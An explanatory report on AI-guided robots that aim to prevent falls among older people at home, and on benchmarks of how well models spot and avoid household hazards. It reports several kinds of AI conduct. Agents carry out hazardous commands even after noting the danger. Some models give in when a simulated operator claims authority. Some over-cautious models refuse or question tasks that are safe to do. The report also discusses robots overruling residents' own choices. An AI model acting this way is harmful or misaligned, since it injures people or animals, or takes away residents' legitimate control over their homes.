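The quickest way to find out about the chair is to ask Ruth what she holds on to at night. A stroke survivor in *I can manage the challenge* described his route from chair to doorpost to railing in one sentence. But Ruth's account may leave things out. Older people often underestimate their own risk of falling while recommending precautions to others, according to earlier research cited in *Older Adults’ and Professionals’ Attitudes Towards Stair-Fall Prevention Interventions*. If Ruth agrees, her therapist's report could add details of her balance and equipment.

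A robot can measure some abilities itself. *Assessing Physical Frailty and Fall-Risk Indicators with Social Robots* (2026) tested one that assesses older adults' frailty in a controlled healthcare setting. Participants with limited balance often needed to hold on to something, which invalidates a balance test, so the researchers want future robots to detect this and stop the test. In a home, the same observation would be useful to record, because seeing Ruth hold the chair once at two in the morning would reveal more about what the chair is for than a month of daytime pictures.

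Testing a frail person's balance can tire them and make a fall more likely. The researchers suggest that a robot could skip a test if the person feels unsafe, or begin with a single rise from a chair.

Ruth's profile could be very short: she is unsteady in poor light, takes her walking frame to the chair, holds on to the back of the chair, and gets up about twice a night. Each entry needs a date and a source so that a carer can tell what Ruth reported from what the robot inferred. Otherwise, a visiting grandson's brisk walk down the hallway could be taken as evidence that Ruth walks well.

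### Foreseeing how home and person meet

Some hazards arise only from the combination of a person and a task. Romli and colleagues give the example of someone with good balance who stands on tiptoe to reach a high cupboard. An assessor could inspect the cupboard and test the person's balance and find nothing wrong with either.

To foresee such hazards, the robot has to go through the resident's next likely activities step by step. Ruth's next risky activity is a walk to the toilet in the dark. Nobody can predict where the cat will be by then, but Ruth will probably let go of the frame, hold the chair, and step over the cable while reaching for the doorpost. The cable is therefore most dangerous when she has the least support.

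The robot should then repeat the exercise for each change it might make:

- Unplugging the cable would remove the trip hazard but also switch off the night light.
- Putting the frame in a cupboard would leave Ruth to start the walk without it.
- Moving the chair would leave a gap between the frame and the doorpost.
- Lifting the cat would turn a sleeping animal in a known place into a wakeful one somewhere else.

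A robot could not decide what to do about Ruth's chair from general advice alone. The Merck checklist sensibly recommends both furniture stable enough to lean on and hallways clear of clutter, and the chair could fall under either recommendation. If the robot applied only the hallway rule, it would take away Ruth's support.

The robot has to include itself when it predicts hazards. If Ruth's robot stops in the hallway to recharge, it becomes a fifth object on her route. Participants in the workshops for *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (2025) often mentioned that domestic robots could trip people, and wanted the robots to be highly visible and able to move to a safe place.

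A robot can also fail by predicting too many accidents. A language model could easily list fifty that might happen in a hallway, but a resident who heard all fifty would stop listening. The robot needs to rank them by how likely they are and how badly they could hurt this resident.

### Choosing what to do

The robot has five possible responses, and Ruth's hallway calls for all of them at one time or another.

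1. Fix the hazard when the danger is clear, the change is easy to undo, and the resident has agreed to changes of that kind. The robot can run the cable along the wall and around the doorway, still plugged in.

2. Ask when an object may have a use that the robot cannot see. The chair is the obvious case.

3. Warn when the robot cannot safely remove the danger but the resident can avoid it. A warning about the cat is useful when Ruth gets up, and almost useless at nine in the evening.

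4. Leave things alone when they are harmless or needed where they are, like the walking frame and, for now, the cat.

5. Call a person when the problem is urgent or beyond the robot's skill. A missing rail beside the toilet can wait for a therapist, but Ruth lying on the floor cannot.

A calculation shows why the robot should ask before moving the chair. Suppose that leaving the chair there causes 0.02 falls a year if it is only an obstacle, and that taking it away causes 0.4 falls a year if Ruth relies on it. These numbers are invented. If *p* is the probability that she relies on it, moving it without asking is safer than leaving it only when:

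0.4 × p < 0.02 × (1 − p), so p < 0.048

The robot would have to be more than 95% sure that Ruth does not need the chair before moving it. If it were 90% sure, moving the chair would cause an expected 0.04 falls a year, compared with 0.018 for leaving it. Asking her would take a few seconds and could avoid both risks.

A robot that asked about every object would be tiresome, so it needs standing permission to do routine jobs. Many older people would probably give it. In *Robotic support for older adults with cognitive and mobility impairments*, participants rated picking things up from the floor and safety monitoring among the five tasks they would most like a robot to do. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of assistive devices, describes a care robot built for such tasks. The robot, Hobbit, is mainly meant to protect people from falls, partly by picking up objects and patrolling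 the home.

A robot still has to turn a good choice into a safe movement. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) shows that a model can recognise a household risk but fail to avoid it when controlling a robot.

A robot needs a separate procedure for calling for help, because a person who has fallen may be unable to ask for it. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged companion robot that checks on its user when it detects signs that they may be incapacitated. The user can confirm that they are safe, request immediate help or stop the robot's movement. If they do not confirm in time, the system enters emergency mode.

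The researchers tested this system in 105 automated trials and 25 staged physical trials, and one researcher performed all the physical trials. These trials can show that the sequence works, but not how often an older person would fail to answer for a harmless reason, such as having taken out a hearing aid. A shorter wait would bring help sooner but cause more false alarms.

### Getting agreement to changes

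Ruth asked for a tidy hallway, but she may have been thinking only of the cable, so her request doesn't mean she agreed to lose the chair. The robot should explain what a change would mean for her ("you would have nothing to hold between the frame and the door") and accept a no.

Many older people refuse changes to their homes. Participants in *Views and experiences of Malaysian older persons about falls and their prevention* disagreed with suggested modifications and resented interference with their furniture. A 74-year-old woman said, "It is my house, I know best about things in my own home." She may have been partly right, since a resident can know the purpose of an object that looks like clutter to a visitor.

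Older adults do not always accept tailored advice either. In *Examining the impact of a health report card on follow through*, they received recommendations based on their own fall-risk screening and followed 57% of those about home hazards. Uptake was much higher in HARP, which Stark and colleagues designed around shared decisions so that residents controlled the changes to their homes. Free equipment and help with fitting it probably also raised uptake.

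People can make some decisions about a robot before it arrives. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on 21 focus groups with 123 older people and carers in France, the Netherlands and the UK. Participants favoured compromise, persuasion and negotiation when people disagreed over how to use a robot, and they thought agreements made before it arrived were relevant. Ruth could decide on the first day that the robot may move cables, must ask before moving furniture and must never put away her frame.

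Such an agreement should also settle whose instructions the robot follows. In one of Draper and Sorell's scenarios, Louis's family wants his robot to alert them when he falls, but Louis does not want it to. Ruth's daughter might likewise tell the robot to clear the hallway completely. If she bought the robot, its software might treat her as the owner, even though Ruth is the one who walks there at night.

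A resident with dementia may be unable to explain a preference. *Occupational therapy for persons with cognitive impairments* describes attempts to involve such patients in decisions, or at least to find out their preferences by other means. It also identifies the error of disregarding a patient's remaining ability to decide. A robot could learn some preferences from what the resident does. If a resident keeps putting a chair back in the hallway, they probably want it there.

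### When the resident refuses

Ruth might tell the robot to leave the cable where it is. Occupational therapists often face refusals like this. *Ethical tensions in occupational therapy practice* describes a therapist who believed a client had the right to make a potentially dangerous decision because the client understood the risk. The therapist respected the decision, but went home and thought about the client all night.

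Therapists also argue that overruling people does harm, even if nobody records it. In *Assessing Older Adults’ Decision-Making Capacity for Independent Living*, they criticised health services for focusing on physical risks such as falls, which are easier to measure, and rarely considering what people lose when others deny them choices. "We don't have any equation for psychological risk", one said. A robot could easily have the same bias, because its makers can count falls but have no comparable way to measure whether someone still feels at home.

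*The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* notes that a concern for safety alone could lead to a straitjacket and a padded room, which would protect almost anyone from physical harm. A robot that overrules its owner may also fail in practice, because the owner can undo its changes or switch it off.

The case for intervening is strongest when the person does not understand the danger or when the danger threatens someone else. Draper and Sorell's participants tended to put autonomy ahead of other values, but sometimes made an exception for safety. Another therapist in *Ethical tensions in occupational therapy practice* did not object to clients making an informed decision to be unsafe at home, unless they lived in an apartment building and might leave the stove on.

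The right response to the same act can therefore differ between people. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* considers an older person who opens a drawer full of kitchen knives. A carer would usually be wrong to suddenly restrain them, but might be justified if the person had severe suicidal tendencies. Always obeying the person would not solve the problem either. In *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) ask whether a robot should obey an older person who tells it to throw them off a balcony.

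Ruth's cable mainly endangers Ruth, and she understands what it could do, so the robot should explain the risk, perhaps offer to tape the cable down, and then leave it. But if a pan is on a lit burner, Ruth does not answer, and the smoke could reach her neighbours, the robot should turn the burner off and call someone. In cases between these two, it would be safer for a robot to act on objects than on people. Letting a robot turn off a stove should therefore not mean letting it bar a door. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (2025) quotes Sharkey and Sharkey's warning that restraining someone to prevent harm could lead towards "authoritarian robotics".

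A robot's persuasion also needs limits. A relative in the nursing-home study by Zhong and Schmiedel wanted a robot to "motivate but not decide", and a therapist there described trying at least twice to persuade residents to attend therapy. Unlike a therapist, who eventually goes to see someone else, a robot could repeat its advice every evening for a year. A reasonable rule would be to explain once, offer an alternative, and raise the matter again only after something relevant changes, such as a stumble over the cable.

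### Looking again

The robot's list of hazards goes out of date whenever a pet or an object moves. A quick check of the hallway at bedtime would catch a walking frame in the wrong room or a bag that a visitor has left on the floor.

The robot should ask Ruth about her route again after a fall, a hospital stay, a new medicine or a new walking aid, and perhaps suggest a therapist's visit. It should also check on the changes it makes itself. The morning after it moves the cable, it could ask whether the light worked and whether anything felt awkward.

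A robot that updates its profile continuously may miss a slow decline. If Ruth walks 1% more slowly each week, no week looks unusual, but after a year she will have lost about 40% of her speed (0.99⁵² ≈ 0.59). The robot should compare her speed with an older baseline as well as with last week's. The profile also has to allow for improvement. Ruth may stop needing the chair after physiotherapy, so the robot should recheck any entry that nobody has confirmed for months.

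### Privacy

A profile of Ruth's habits includes what she does at night. ACCOMPANY, a European project on companion robots, defined privacy as being able to pursue one's goals and carry out one's choices "unobserved". By that definition, a robot that watches how someone walks to the toilet reduces their privacy even if the images never leave the home.

People disagree about when that is acceptable. Zhong and Schmiedel describe research in which Kim and colleagues asked caregivers and medical staff about filming an older person in the bathroom to detect falls. Medical staff worried about the person's dignity and wanted to respect a request to stop filming, but caregivers thought they needed to observe the person to do their job. The researchers then designed software that analyses how a person's joints move instead of storing camera data.

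A robot's records can also reveal what people hide from healthcare staff. In another of Draper and Sorell's scenarios, Marie has leg ulcers and needs to move about more. She ignores her robot's prompts to walk but tells the nurse that she is moving more. Staff can read the robot's records, so they could discover that this is untrue. That information might help a nurse treat the ulcers better, but Marie might stop trusting the robot.

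Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that robots process data on the device, keep it only briefly, blur images when the detail is not needed, and store summaries instead of recordings. They also want visible signs of what a robot is sensing and who can see the data. Under these rules, Ruth's robot would keep the sentence "holds the chair at night" and delete the video. But even a summary can be sensitive, because a rise in toilet visits could reveal an illness Ruth has not mentioned to her family.

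Watching can also make the information less accurate. Caine and colleagues found that older adults changed their behaviour because of privacy concerns when cameras or robots monitored them, according to *Convolutional Neural Network-Based Embarrassing Situation Detection under Camera for Social Robot*. Ruth might avoid the chair if she thought her daughter would see her holding it. This is a reason for the robot to ask first, and to watch only if her answer leaves out something important and she agrees to be watched.

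### Systems that adapt to a person

RAMCIP, a European robot for people with mild cognitive impairment or early dementia, most closely matches the six abilities. According to CORDIS's *Robotic Assistant for MCI patients at home*, the robot used models of the user and the home to decide when and how to help. Its software relied on a POMDP, a method for choosing actions when sensors cannot fully determine what is happening. *Assessment of Perceived Attractiveness, Usability, and Societal Impact* describes early test scenarios that included detecting a fall and helping someone turn off an electrical appliance.

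RAMCIP later spent more than a week in each of 12 homes in Barcelona. CORDIS reports that the robot completed all its target tasks and that users found it usable and acceptable overall. CORDIS also suggests that the robot could help people avoid falls, but the trial was far too small to test this. Twelve people would have about 0.4 falls between them in a week at the fall rate of the comparison group in OTIS, the large English trial.

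A simpler design adapts only to whether a person falls often. Malinsky, McNicoll and Gravenstein (2025), in *Robots in Nursing Homes*, plan to have a robot with an infrared camera patrol dementia units during evening and night shifts. It would visit known "frequent fallers" two or three times an hour and other residents once or twice. If a frequent faller tried to get out of bed, the robot would ask them to sit down and would call the staff.

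The paper is a plan and reports no results. Even if the robot visited every 20 minutes, patrols alone would be better at finding people who had fallen than at reaching people as they got up. Asking someone to wait works only if help comes soon, particularly if they need the toilet, and a private home may have no staff to help.

Other systems adapt to how safe people feel. *Integrating Perceptions* (Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi, 2025) adds a personal parameter, ρ, to a model of safety that otherwise relies on measurements such as distance and speed. People's responses fell into a few types, so a robot might not have to learn about each user from scratch. But someone can feel safe beside a robot that could knock them over, so a robot for Ruth would need to account for her balance as well as her comfort.

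*PSG-Agent* (2025) applies a similar idea to software agents, which carry out tasks on a computer. Its benchmark includes medical and daily-life situations in which the same request can be safe for one user and unsafe for another. Ruth's robot needs something close to this, but it would have to find out much of her profile for itself and act on it in a physical home.

A robot would also need to adapt to the room it is in. *Embodiment Meets Environment* (2026) tested caregiving robots that adjust their behaviour to their surroundings. Five participants per scenario rated how safe and appropriate the robots seemed. The participants were 20 to 26 years old, so their ratings are weak evidence of how well the robots would suit someone who needs a chair to reach the toilet.

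## How well do present AI models recognise and avoid household hazards?

AI models usually answer correctly when asked whether a household scene is dangerous. They do much worse when they have to search a room for hazards themselves, and many carry out dangerous instructions when controlling a robot. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, and very little of it concerns older people.

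The research covers two main kinds of model. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Researchers call it a VLM agent when it controls a robot by calling movement tools, such as a command to pick something up at a chosen point in the camera image. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. In a closed-loop test, either kind of model acts, receives new images and acts again, and researchers judge it by the outcome.

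### Searching a simulated home

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can do the first part of a home visit, which is to walk around and find hazards. The model starts at a fixed spot in a simulated room and receives a first-person picture. At each step it can walk forward, turn, look up or down, report a hazard or end the inspection. It has at most 20 steps and is not told how many hazards there are.

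The 1,000 tasks contain 3,000 hazards of five types:

- fire, such as paper beside a lit stove
- electric shock, such as an appliance in a sink
- falling objects, such as a coffee pot at the edge of a refrigerator
- trips, such as a banana in a hallway
- child safety, such as a kitchen knife on a TV stand

A report counts as correct only if it gives both the right type of hazard and the right objects. The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of reports that are correct) and recall (the share of hazards found):

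F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Inspector | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human, on 50 of the tasks | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4 | 29.9 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4 | 31.2 | 30.8 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 58.9 | 17.8 | 27.3 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 45.7 | 19.3 | 27.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.8 | 14.0 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model | 47.2 | 11.6 | 18.7 |
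| The same small model after training on hazards | 58.3 | 37.1 | 45.3 |

Yao and colleagues emphasise that the models miss hazards more often than they report false ones, which is true of most of them. GLM-5V-Turbo, for example, missed about 2,470 hazards and made only about 370 false reports. But Seed-2.0-Pro's scores imply roughly 1,270 false reports as well as 2,100 misses. GPT-5.5 made about as many false reports as misses, and more than two false reports for every correct one.

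Trip hazards were the easiest for most models to find. GPT-5.5 found 57% of them, compared with 15% of the child-safety hazards and 9% of the fire hazards. This is mildly encouraging for fall prevention, but the trip hazards are all objects on the floor. The test has no category for a missing handrail, a dark staircase or a chair that is too low to get out of.

The models barely explored, which is part of the problem. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, and its score dropped by only 2.4 points when it could not walk. The trained model walked much more and lost 16.1 points under the same restriction.

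Yao and colleagues mainly blame poor recognition of risk, but the way they built the test complicates that explanation. They used GPT-5.5 to filter the candidate hazards, giving it ten views of each one and a hint about the intended danger. GPT-5.5 had already accepted every hazard in the test as visible and dangerous, yet it missed more than two thirds of them as an inspector. This suggests that models can often recognise a hazard once someone points to it, but have more difficulty noticing one without help.

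The filter also makes the human score higher than it would be in a real home, because it removed hazards that were hard to see, keeping only 580 of 3,042 candidates. The models' scores may be out of date, because the test did not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Argon, which researchers have since tested as robot controllers.

### Answering questions about danger

Scores are much higher when the question directs the model to the danger. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, present ASIMOV-2.0, an expanded version of the ASIMOV benchmark. They used AI models to turn injury reports from about 100 American hospitals into short written scenarios and videos. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model being tested must choose the most likely injury from four options,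 rate how severe it could be, and judge the effect of a proposed action.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 chose the right injury in an average of 92.3% of the 319 written scenarios. Accuracy was lower on questions about actions, where top models scored 74% on the effect of a proposed action and 66% on how severe the remaining risk would be. A robot needs to judge both whenever it tries to make a home safer.

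Models were also less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. A written scenario mentions the hazard, such as a pill, whereas a robot has to find it in a camera view of the whole room. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had difficulty with timing, placing the last moment for preventing an injury within half a second of the human raters' answer in only 56% of the videos.

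Another part of ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether models stay within a robot's limits. The model receives a rule, such as a maximum weight for each arm, and must point to objects in a picture that the robot can safely handle. Models broke the rules in 38.6% to 75% of cases. All these results date from September 2025, and newer models may do better.

*TSHA* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on pictures and videos of indoor hazards, including some real photographs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the right description from four options 91% of the time, but scored 71% for accuracy when it had to list the hazards itself. The paper concludes that models find it easier to choose a description than to identify hazards unaided. This may be right, but the multiple-choice questions used single images, while the open questions used AI-generated videos and panoramas with several hazards.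 The harder material could also have contributed to the drop.

Some models also had trouble judging whether a room contained any hazard. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered only 34% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, possibly because it reported danger in ordinary rooms. Such false alarms would be tiresome for the people living there.

*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a different test from the similarly named HomeSafeBench, uses 438 videos in which a household robot does something dangerous, and scores how early a model raises the alarm. The best time to raise it is before a deadline set 200 milliseconds ahead of the point of no return. The researchers found that current VLMs often miss important objects and struggle to predict what will happen next. All 438 videos contain a hazard, so a monitor that always sounded the alarm would get full marks on detection rate alone.

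### Photographs and videos of real homes

The most useful comparison would give an AI model and an occupational therapist the same pictures of older people's homes. Peking University Third Hospital has registered a study of this kind, *Assessing the Performance of GPT-4o in Evaluating the Safety of Home Environment*. The hospital plans to photograph seven areas, including the entrance and bedroom, in the homes of 20 older people in Beijing, and have GPT-4o and a therapist score them on the same scale. The registry entry gives a start date of March 2025, lists the study as still recruiting and reports no results.

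*Vision-Based Digital Twin and AI Agent Framework* (Jing, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a pilot study of a system that turns a smartphone video of a home into a three-dimensional model, measures things such as doorways, and checks them against a structured list of risks. The researchers tried it in five homes and, in two of them, compared the results in detail with one person's manual assessment. The system found 78% to 100% of the risks on that person's list, but only 45% to 70% of the risks it reported were on the list.

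Jing and colleagues' results are nearly the opposite of those in HomeSafeBench, where most models missed far more hazards than they falsely reported. A plausible explanation is that Jing and colleagues' system starts with specific risks to check and a person carries the camera through the home, while in HomeSafeBench the model has to decide where to go. The system's low precision is also hard to interpret because one assessor's list is an unreliable standard, and two homes are too few to support a firm conclusion.

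Do, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Multimodal Large Language Models for Fall Risk Reduction in Older Adults*, asked Google's Gemini for fall-prevention advice on 27 photographs of lived-in rooms and had it edit each photograph to show the changes it recommended. Raters judged the advice unsafe in 1 of 54 ratings with an ordinary prompt, and in none with a more detailed prompt based on CDC leaflets. But with each prompt, raters found an implausible or hazardous change in the edited photograph in 6 of 54 ratings.

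Those ratings show that the advice was mostly harmless, but they do not measure how many hazards Gemini missed. Do and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to compare Gemini with a professional home assessment, and they intend it to supplement therapists rather than replace them.

*Video based fall risk assessment*, a small study of simulated home-care footage, reports that the open video model LLaVA-NeXTVideo matched experts on six of seven simple risk factors and both complex ones. The model consistently failed on two others that required clinical judgement or had little visual data.

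Working from photographs also limited the therapists in the Malaysian study of remote assessment, and Ainuddin and colleagues suggest giving the checklist questions to whoever takes the pictures. A robot could retake a picture from a better angle, but it would first have to recognise that the original was inadequate.

Research on AI and falls has mostly left out the home. *Are We Missing the Environmental Factors in AI-Based Fall Risk Models?* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) searched more than 10,000 records for AI models that predict falls among older people living in the community. Only nine studies included anything about the person's surroundings, and three of those used computer vision or robots.

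### Controlling a robot in a dangerous scene

A robot that recognises a hazard can still cause harm. *Look Before You Jump In*, published in November 2026, presents LBJ-Bench, which tests for this problem using a simulated robot arm at a table. In one scene, the instruction is to close a microwave while a cat sits in the path of the door. When asked about the risk, GPT-6 Astra identified closing the door as dangerous. When it controlled the arm, its plan included keeping clear of the cat, but it closed the door and hit the cat.

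LBJ-Bench has 91 hazardous scenes and 12 safe ones. The hazards come from British housing safety guidance, an international guide to child safety in products, and home insurance surveys. They include fire, contact with hot objects, collisions, electric shock, poisoning and property damage. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should refuse them.

The VLM agent receives pictures from a main camera and a camera on the arm's wrist, and returns up to three commands at a time. One possible command is to refuse. The agent's instructions do not mention safety, but they state that the home and everything in the images are real. Without that statement, agents often called the baby a doll before acting on it.

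The researchers tested twelve VLM agents with three versions of each hazardous instruction, so each agent had 273 attempts. They also asked each model, without letting it act, whether following the same instructions would pose a safety risk. "Failed" in the table means the agent neither caused the harm nor refused on safety grounds, often because it could not do the task.

| Model | Judged risky when asked (%) | Refused (%) | Failed (%) | Caused harm (%) |
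|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93 | 72 | 2 | 26 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 88 | 72 | 4 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99 | 59 | 10 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89 | 57 | 4 | 39 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93 | 25 | 28 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 96 | 13 | 24 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 11 | 35 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90 | 8 | 22 | 70 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 7 | 26 | 67 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93 | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48 | 0 | 92 | 7 |
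| Gemma 4 31B | 94 | 0 | 84 | 16 |

Ten of the twelve models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. Qwen3-VL-235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 4 31B rarely managed to do what the instruction asked, so their low harm rates are not evidence of caution.

The models scored much higher at judging risk than at acting safely, but the judging scores may overstate their ability. The risk question covered only hazardous instructions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Some models may be good at spotting danger, while others may simply agree that there is a risk whenever asked.

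Harm was most common when the instruction sounded ordinary and only the picture showed the danger, as with "turn on the stove". Agents caused harm in 49.7% of those episodes, compared with 25.2% when the original instruction stated the harm. An older person asking a robot for help would usually give an ordinary-sounding instruction. Of the refusals for safety reasons, 88% came before the arm had moved.

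### Why the agents caused harm

After acting, each agent wrote a short note about what it was doing. The researchers used an AI model to sort the 1,224 harmful episodes by what those notes contained, and human annotators agreed with it on 98 of 100 samples.

| Type of failure | What the notes showed | Share of harmful episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | No mention of the victim, or of the hazard as a hazard | 48.7% |
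| Reasoning | A correct mention, but no sign that the action was dangerous | 26.2% |
| Alignment | An awareness of some danger, but the agent went ahead | 16.3% |
| Perception | A mistake about the victim or hazard, such as calling a lit stove off | 8.7% |

In about half of the harmful episodes, the agent's notes show no sign that it took the danger into account. The notes are imperfect evidence, since the agent wrote them after choosing its actions and may have left something out.

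The most cautious models showed a different pattern. Claude Fable 5.2 showed awareness of some danger in 67.6% of its harmful episodes, but sometimes not the danger that made the episode harmful. For example, when it placed medicine beside a baby, it noted that it was staying clear of the baby. The arm did not touch the baby, but it left the medicine within the baby's reach.

Poisoning was the hardest category for the agents overall. The robot's task was to put a closed bottle of medicine or cleaning product next to food, or within reach of a baby or kitten. Agents refused in 6.7% of these episodes and caused harm in 61.1%. They mentioned the hazard in their notes in 7.8%. No harm occurs when the robot puts the bottle down, which may explain why the danger is easy to miss.

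Many hazards for older people do not cause harm until later. If a robot leaves a bag in the hallway at nine in the evening, the resident could trip on it when she gets up at two. Agents in LBJ-Bench overlooked the hazard more often when no living being was at risk in the scene. Attention failures made up 70% of the harmful episodes in those scenes, compared with 15% to 17% when the victim was a baby or kitten. This suggests that a robot might do worse when the person at risk is asleep in another room, though the test did not include that situation.

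### From advice to action

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) examined the gap more closely by giving models the same problem in six forms. In the first, a model reads a description of a scene and says what an imagined robot should do. Later forms address the model as the robot, replace the description with a picture, ask for a complete plan of commands, and have the model give one command at a time. In the last, the model controls a simulated arm. Every form contains the information that reveals the hazard.

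Alt tested six vision-language models in 11,480 episodes on eleven tasks, six set in a laboratory and five in a family kitchen. The kitchen tasks include lighting a candle beneath a curtain, putting down a flammable aerosol over a hob that the robot has just switched off, and moving a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box.

Across all six models, the share of hazardous tasks that ended in an unsafe action rose from 14% in the first form to 47% with the simulated arm. For the kitchen tasks alone, it rose from 14% to 52%. In the knife task, the models chose the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes when they gave a single answer, but in 69 of 120 when they issued commands one at a time.

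The increase came almost entirely from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra stayed at or below 10% throughout, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31%.

GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 39% of episodes in LBJ-Bench, about four times its highest rate in SayDo, so the closed models can't be assumed to be safe robot controllers. The tests differ in several ways that could explain the gap. SayDo provides ready-made skills such as "pour", gives the model background about the household or laboratory, and uses different hazards. Neither study shows which of these differences affected the results, so a good score on one test is weak evidence of how a model would behave in another kitchen.

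The studies also differ on why models act unsafely. In SayDo, models flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of unsafe episodes, whereas attention failures were the most common type in LBJ-Bench. Part of this difference comes from SayDo's single-answer forms, in which models flagged the hazard in 90% of unsafe episodes, compared with 55% when they gave commands step by step.

When a model declined an instruction, a simulated operator insisted up to three times, first with a reassurance and later by claiming authority. Models that had declined then complied in 10% of chat episodes and 22% of episodes with step-by-step control. Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original instruction without pressure in only 2 of 220 step-by-step episodes, but complied under pressure in another 54. The two GPT models never complied after declining.

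The GPT models' caution also made them less useful. With step-by-step control, they left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks undone, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models, though the simulator caused some of these failures. When Alt added a safe way to do a hazardous task, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife, the GPT models still declined or asked a question 84% of the time.

However, a robot should sometimes give way to an older resident, as when Ruth wants the cable in her hallway left alone. Alt's tasks exclude cases where the operator is entitled to accept a risk to themselves, so a model that never gives way could do well on SayDo but wrongly overrule Ruth.

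### Longer chores

Most household chores involve many steps, any of which could go wrong. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models using only written descriptions of homes. The models first judged whether single actions, such as wiping a hot stove burner, were safe. The best model, Qwen3-32B, was right 92.6% of the time. The models then planned whole chores, such as making breakfast, in scenes with an average of 12 potential hazards. Gemini 3 Pro produced a safe and successful plan for 78% of the chores, and no other model reached 65%.

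Farag and colleagues see this as a gap between recognising hazards and planning safely, but part of the gap arises because a single mistake makes the whole chore unsafe. If a model handled each of 12 independent hazards correctly 98% of the time, it would complete the chore safely only 78% of the time (0.98¹² ≈ 0.78). The resident faces the risk of the whole chore, so a robot needs extremely reliable judgement at each step, even if its planning is no worse than its recognition.

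*Look Before You Jump In* tested eight VLAs, including versions of OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀.₅, in the same scenes as the VLM agents and found a more basic problem. The VLAs almost never refrained from acting when there was a hazard. Only the original OpenVLA ever stayed still, in 4.4% of hazardous episodes, and it also failed to complete any of the safe tasks.

The vision-language-action models caused relatively little harm because they were bad at the tasks. After training on harmless examples with similar objects, π₀.₅ completed more of the safe tasks, but its harm rate also rose from 19% to 35%. Better robot skills could therefore make a home more dangerous if nothing else improves.

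### Reminders, checks and training

LBJ-Bench found that reminding VLM agents that the people, babies and animals in the images were living beings helped a little, raising refusals from 27.3% to 36.6% and lowering harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. Asking agents to write out their reasoning before acting made almost no difference. Because the reminder is about those shown in the images, it may do less to protect a resident who is out of view.

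A separate check before each action might help more, since models usually recognise a danger when asked. The robot's software could first ask the model LBJ-Bench's risk question and stop if the answer is yes. Alt similarly suggests a monitor that compares each command with what is known about the objects. Judging whether such a check is practical would require knowing how often it would stop the robot unnecessarily, which the risk question does not measure.

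There is some evidence from chatbots that analysing the risk before answering makes responses safer. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on requests that are riskier for an older person, such as how to repair a ceiling light alone in the dark. The share of safe responses ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most models recognised at least 60% of the risky requests when asked directly, but many still gave unsafe answers. Adding a program that analysed the risk first and passed its reasoning to the chatbot raised DeepSeek-V3.2's safe responses from 40% to 92%.

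Training can also change behaviour. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSHACKLES*, edited real pictures of robots to add dangers such as a knife near a person's hand or an overflowing sink, and tested thirteen robot control models. Training one model, WoG, on such scenes cut its unsafe rate from 98.92% to 9.67%. This is the largest change from training, but it needs careful interpretation because the study counted any response other than near-complete stillness as unsafe.

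All the dangerous training examples were AI-generated, while the safe ones were real recordings. WoG could therefore have learned to stop when a picture looks edited, and it would still get the same result on a test made only of edited, dangerous scenes. Researchers would also need to test it on edited pictures of safe scenes to show that it had learned about danger.

### Whose injuries do the tests cover?

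These tests mostly concern children, pets or nobody in particular:

| Test | Who or what could be harmed |
|---|---|
| HomeSafeBench | An unspecified resident; a child in one of the five categories |
| TSHA | Mostly unspecified; 71 of 12,720 recorded hazards are in a group for children and vulnerable people |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | People like those in hospital injury reports |
| HomeSafe-Bench | People near a robot, and property |
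| LBJ-Bench | A human hand, a baby, a kitten, a puppy, and property |
| SayDo | Laboratory staff, and a household with a child |
| CAPSafe | An unspecified household, and property |
| ROBOSHACKLES | A human hand or a whole person near the robot |

None of these tests is designed to vary the resident's age, balance or memory while keeping the room the same. ASIMOV-2.0 comes closest, because its written scenarios include relevant details about the injured person. But its questions are only about what could happen to that person, and do not test whether the model's answer would change for someone else.

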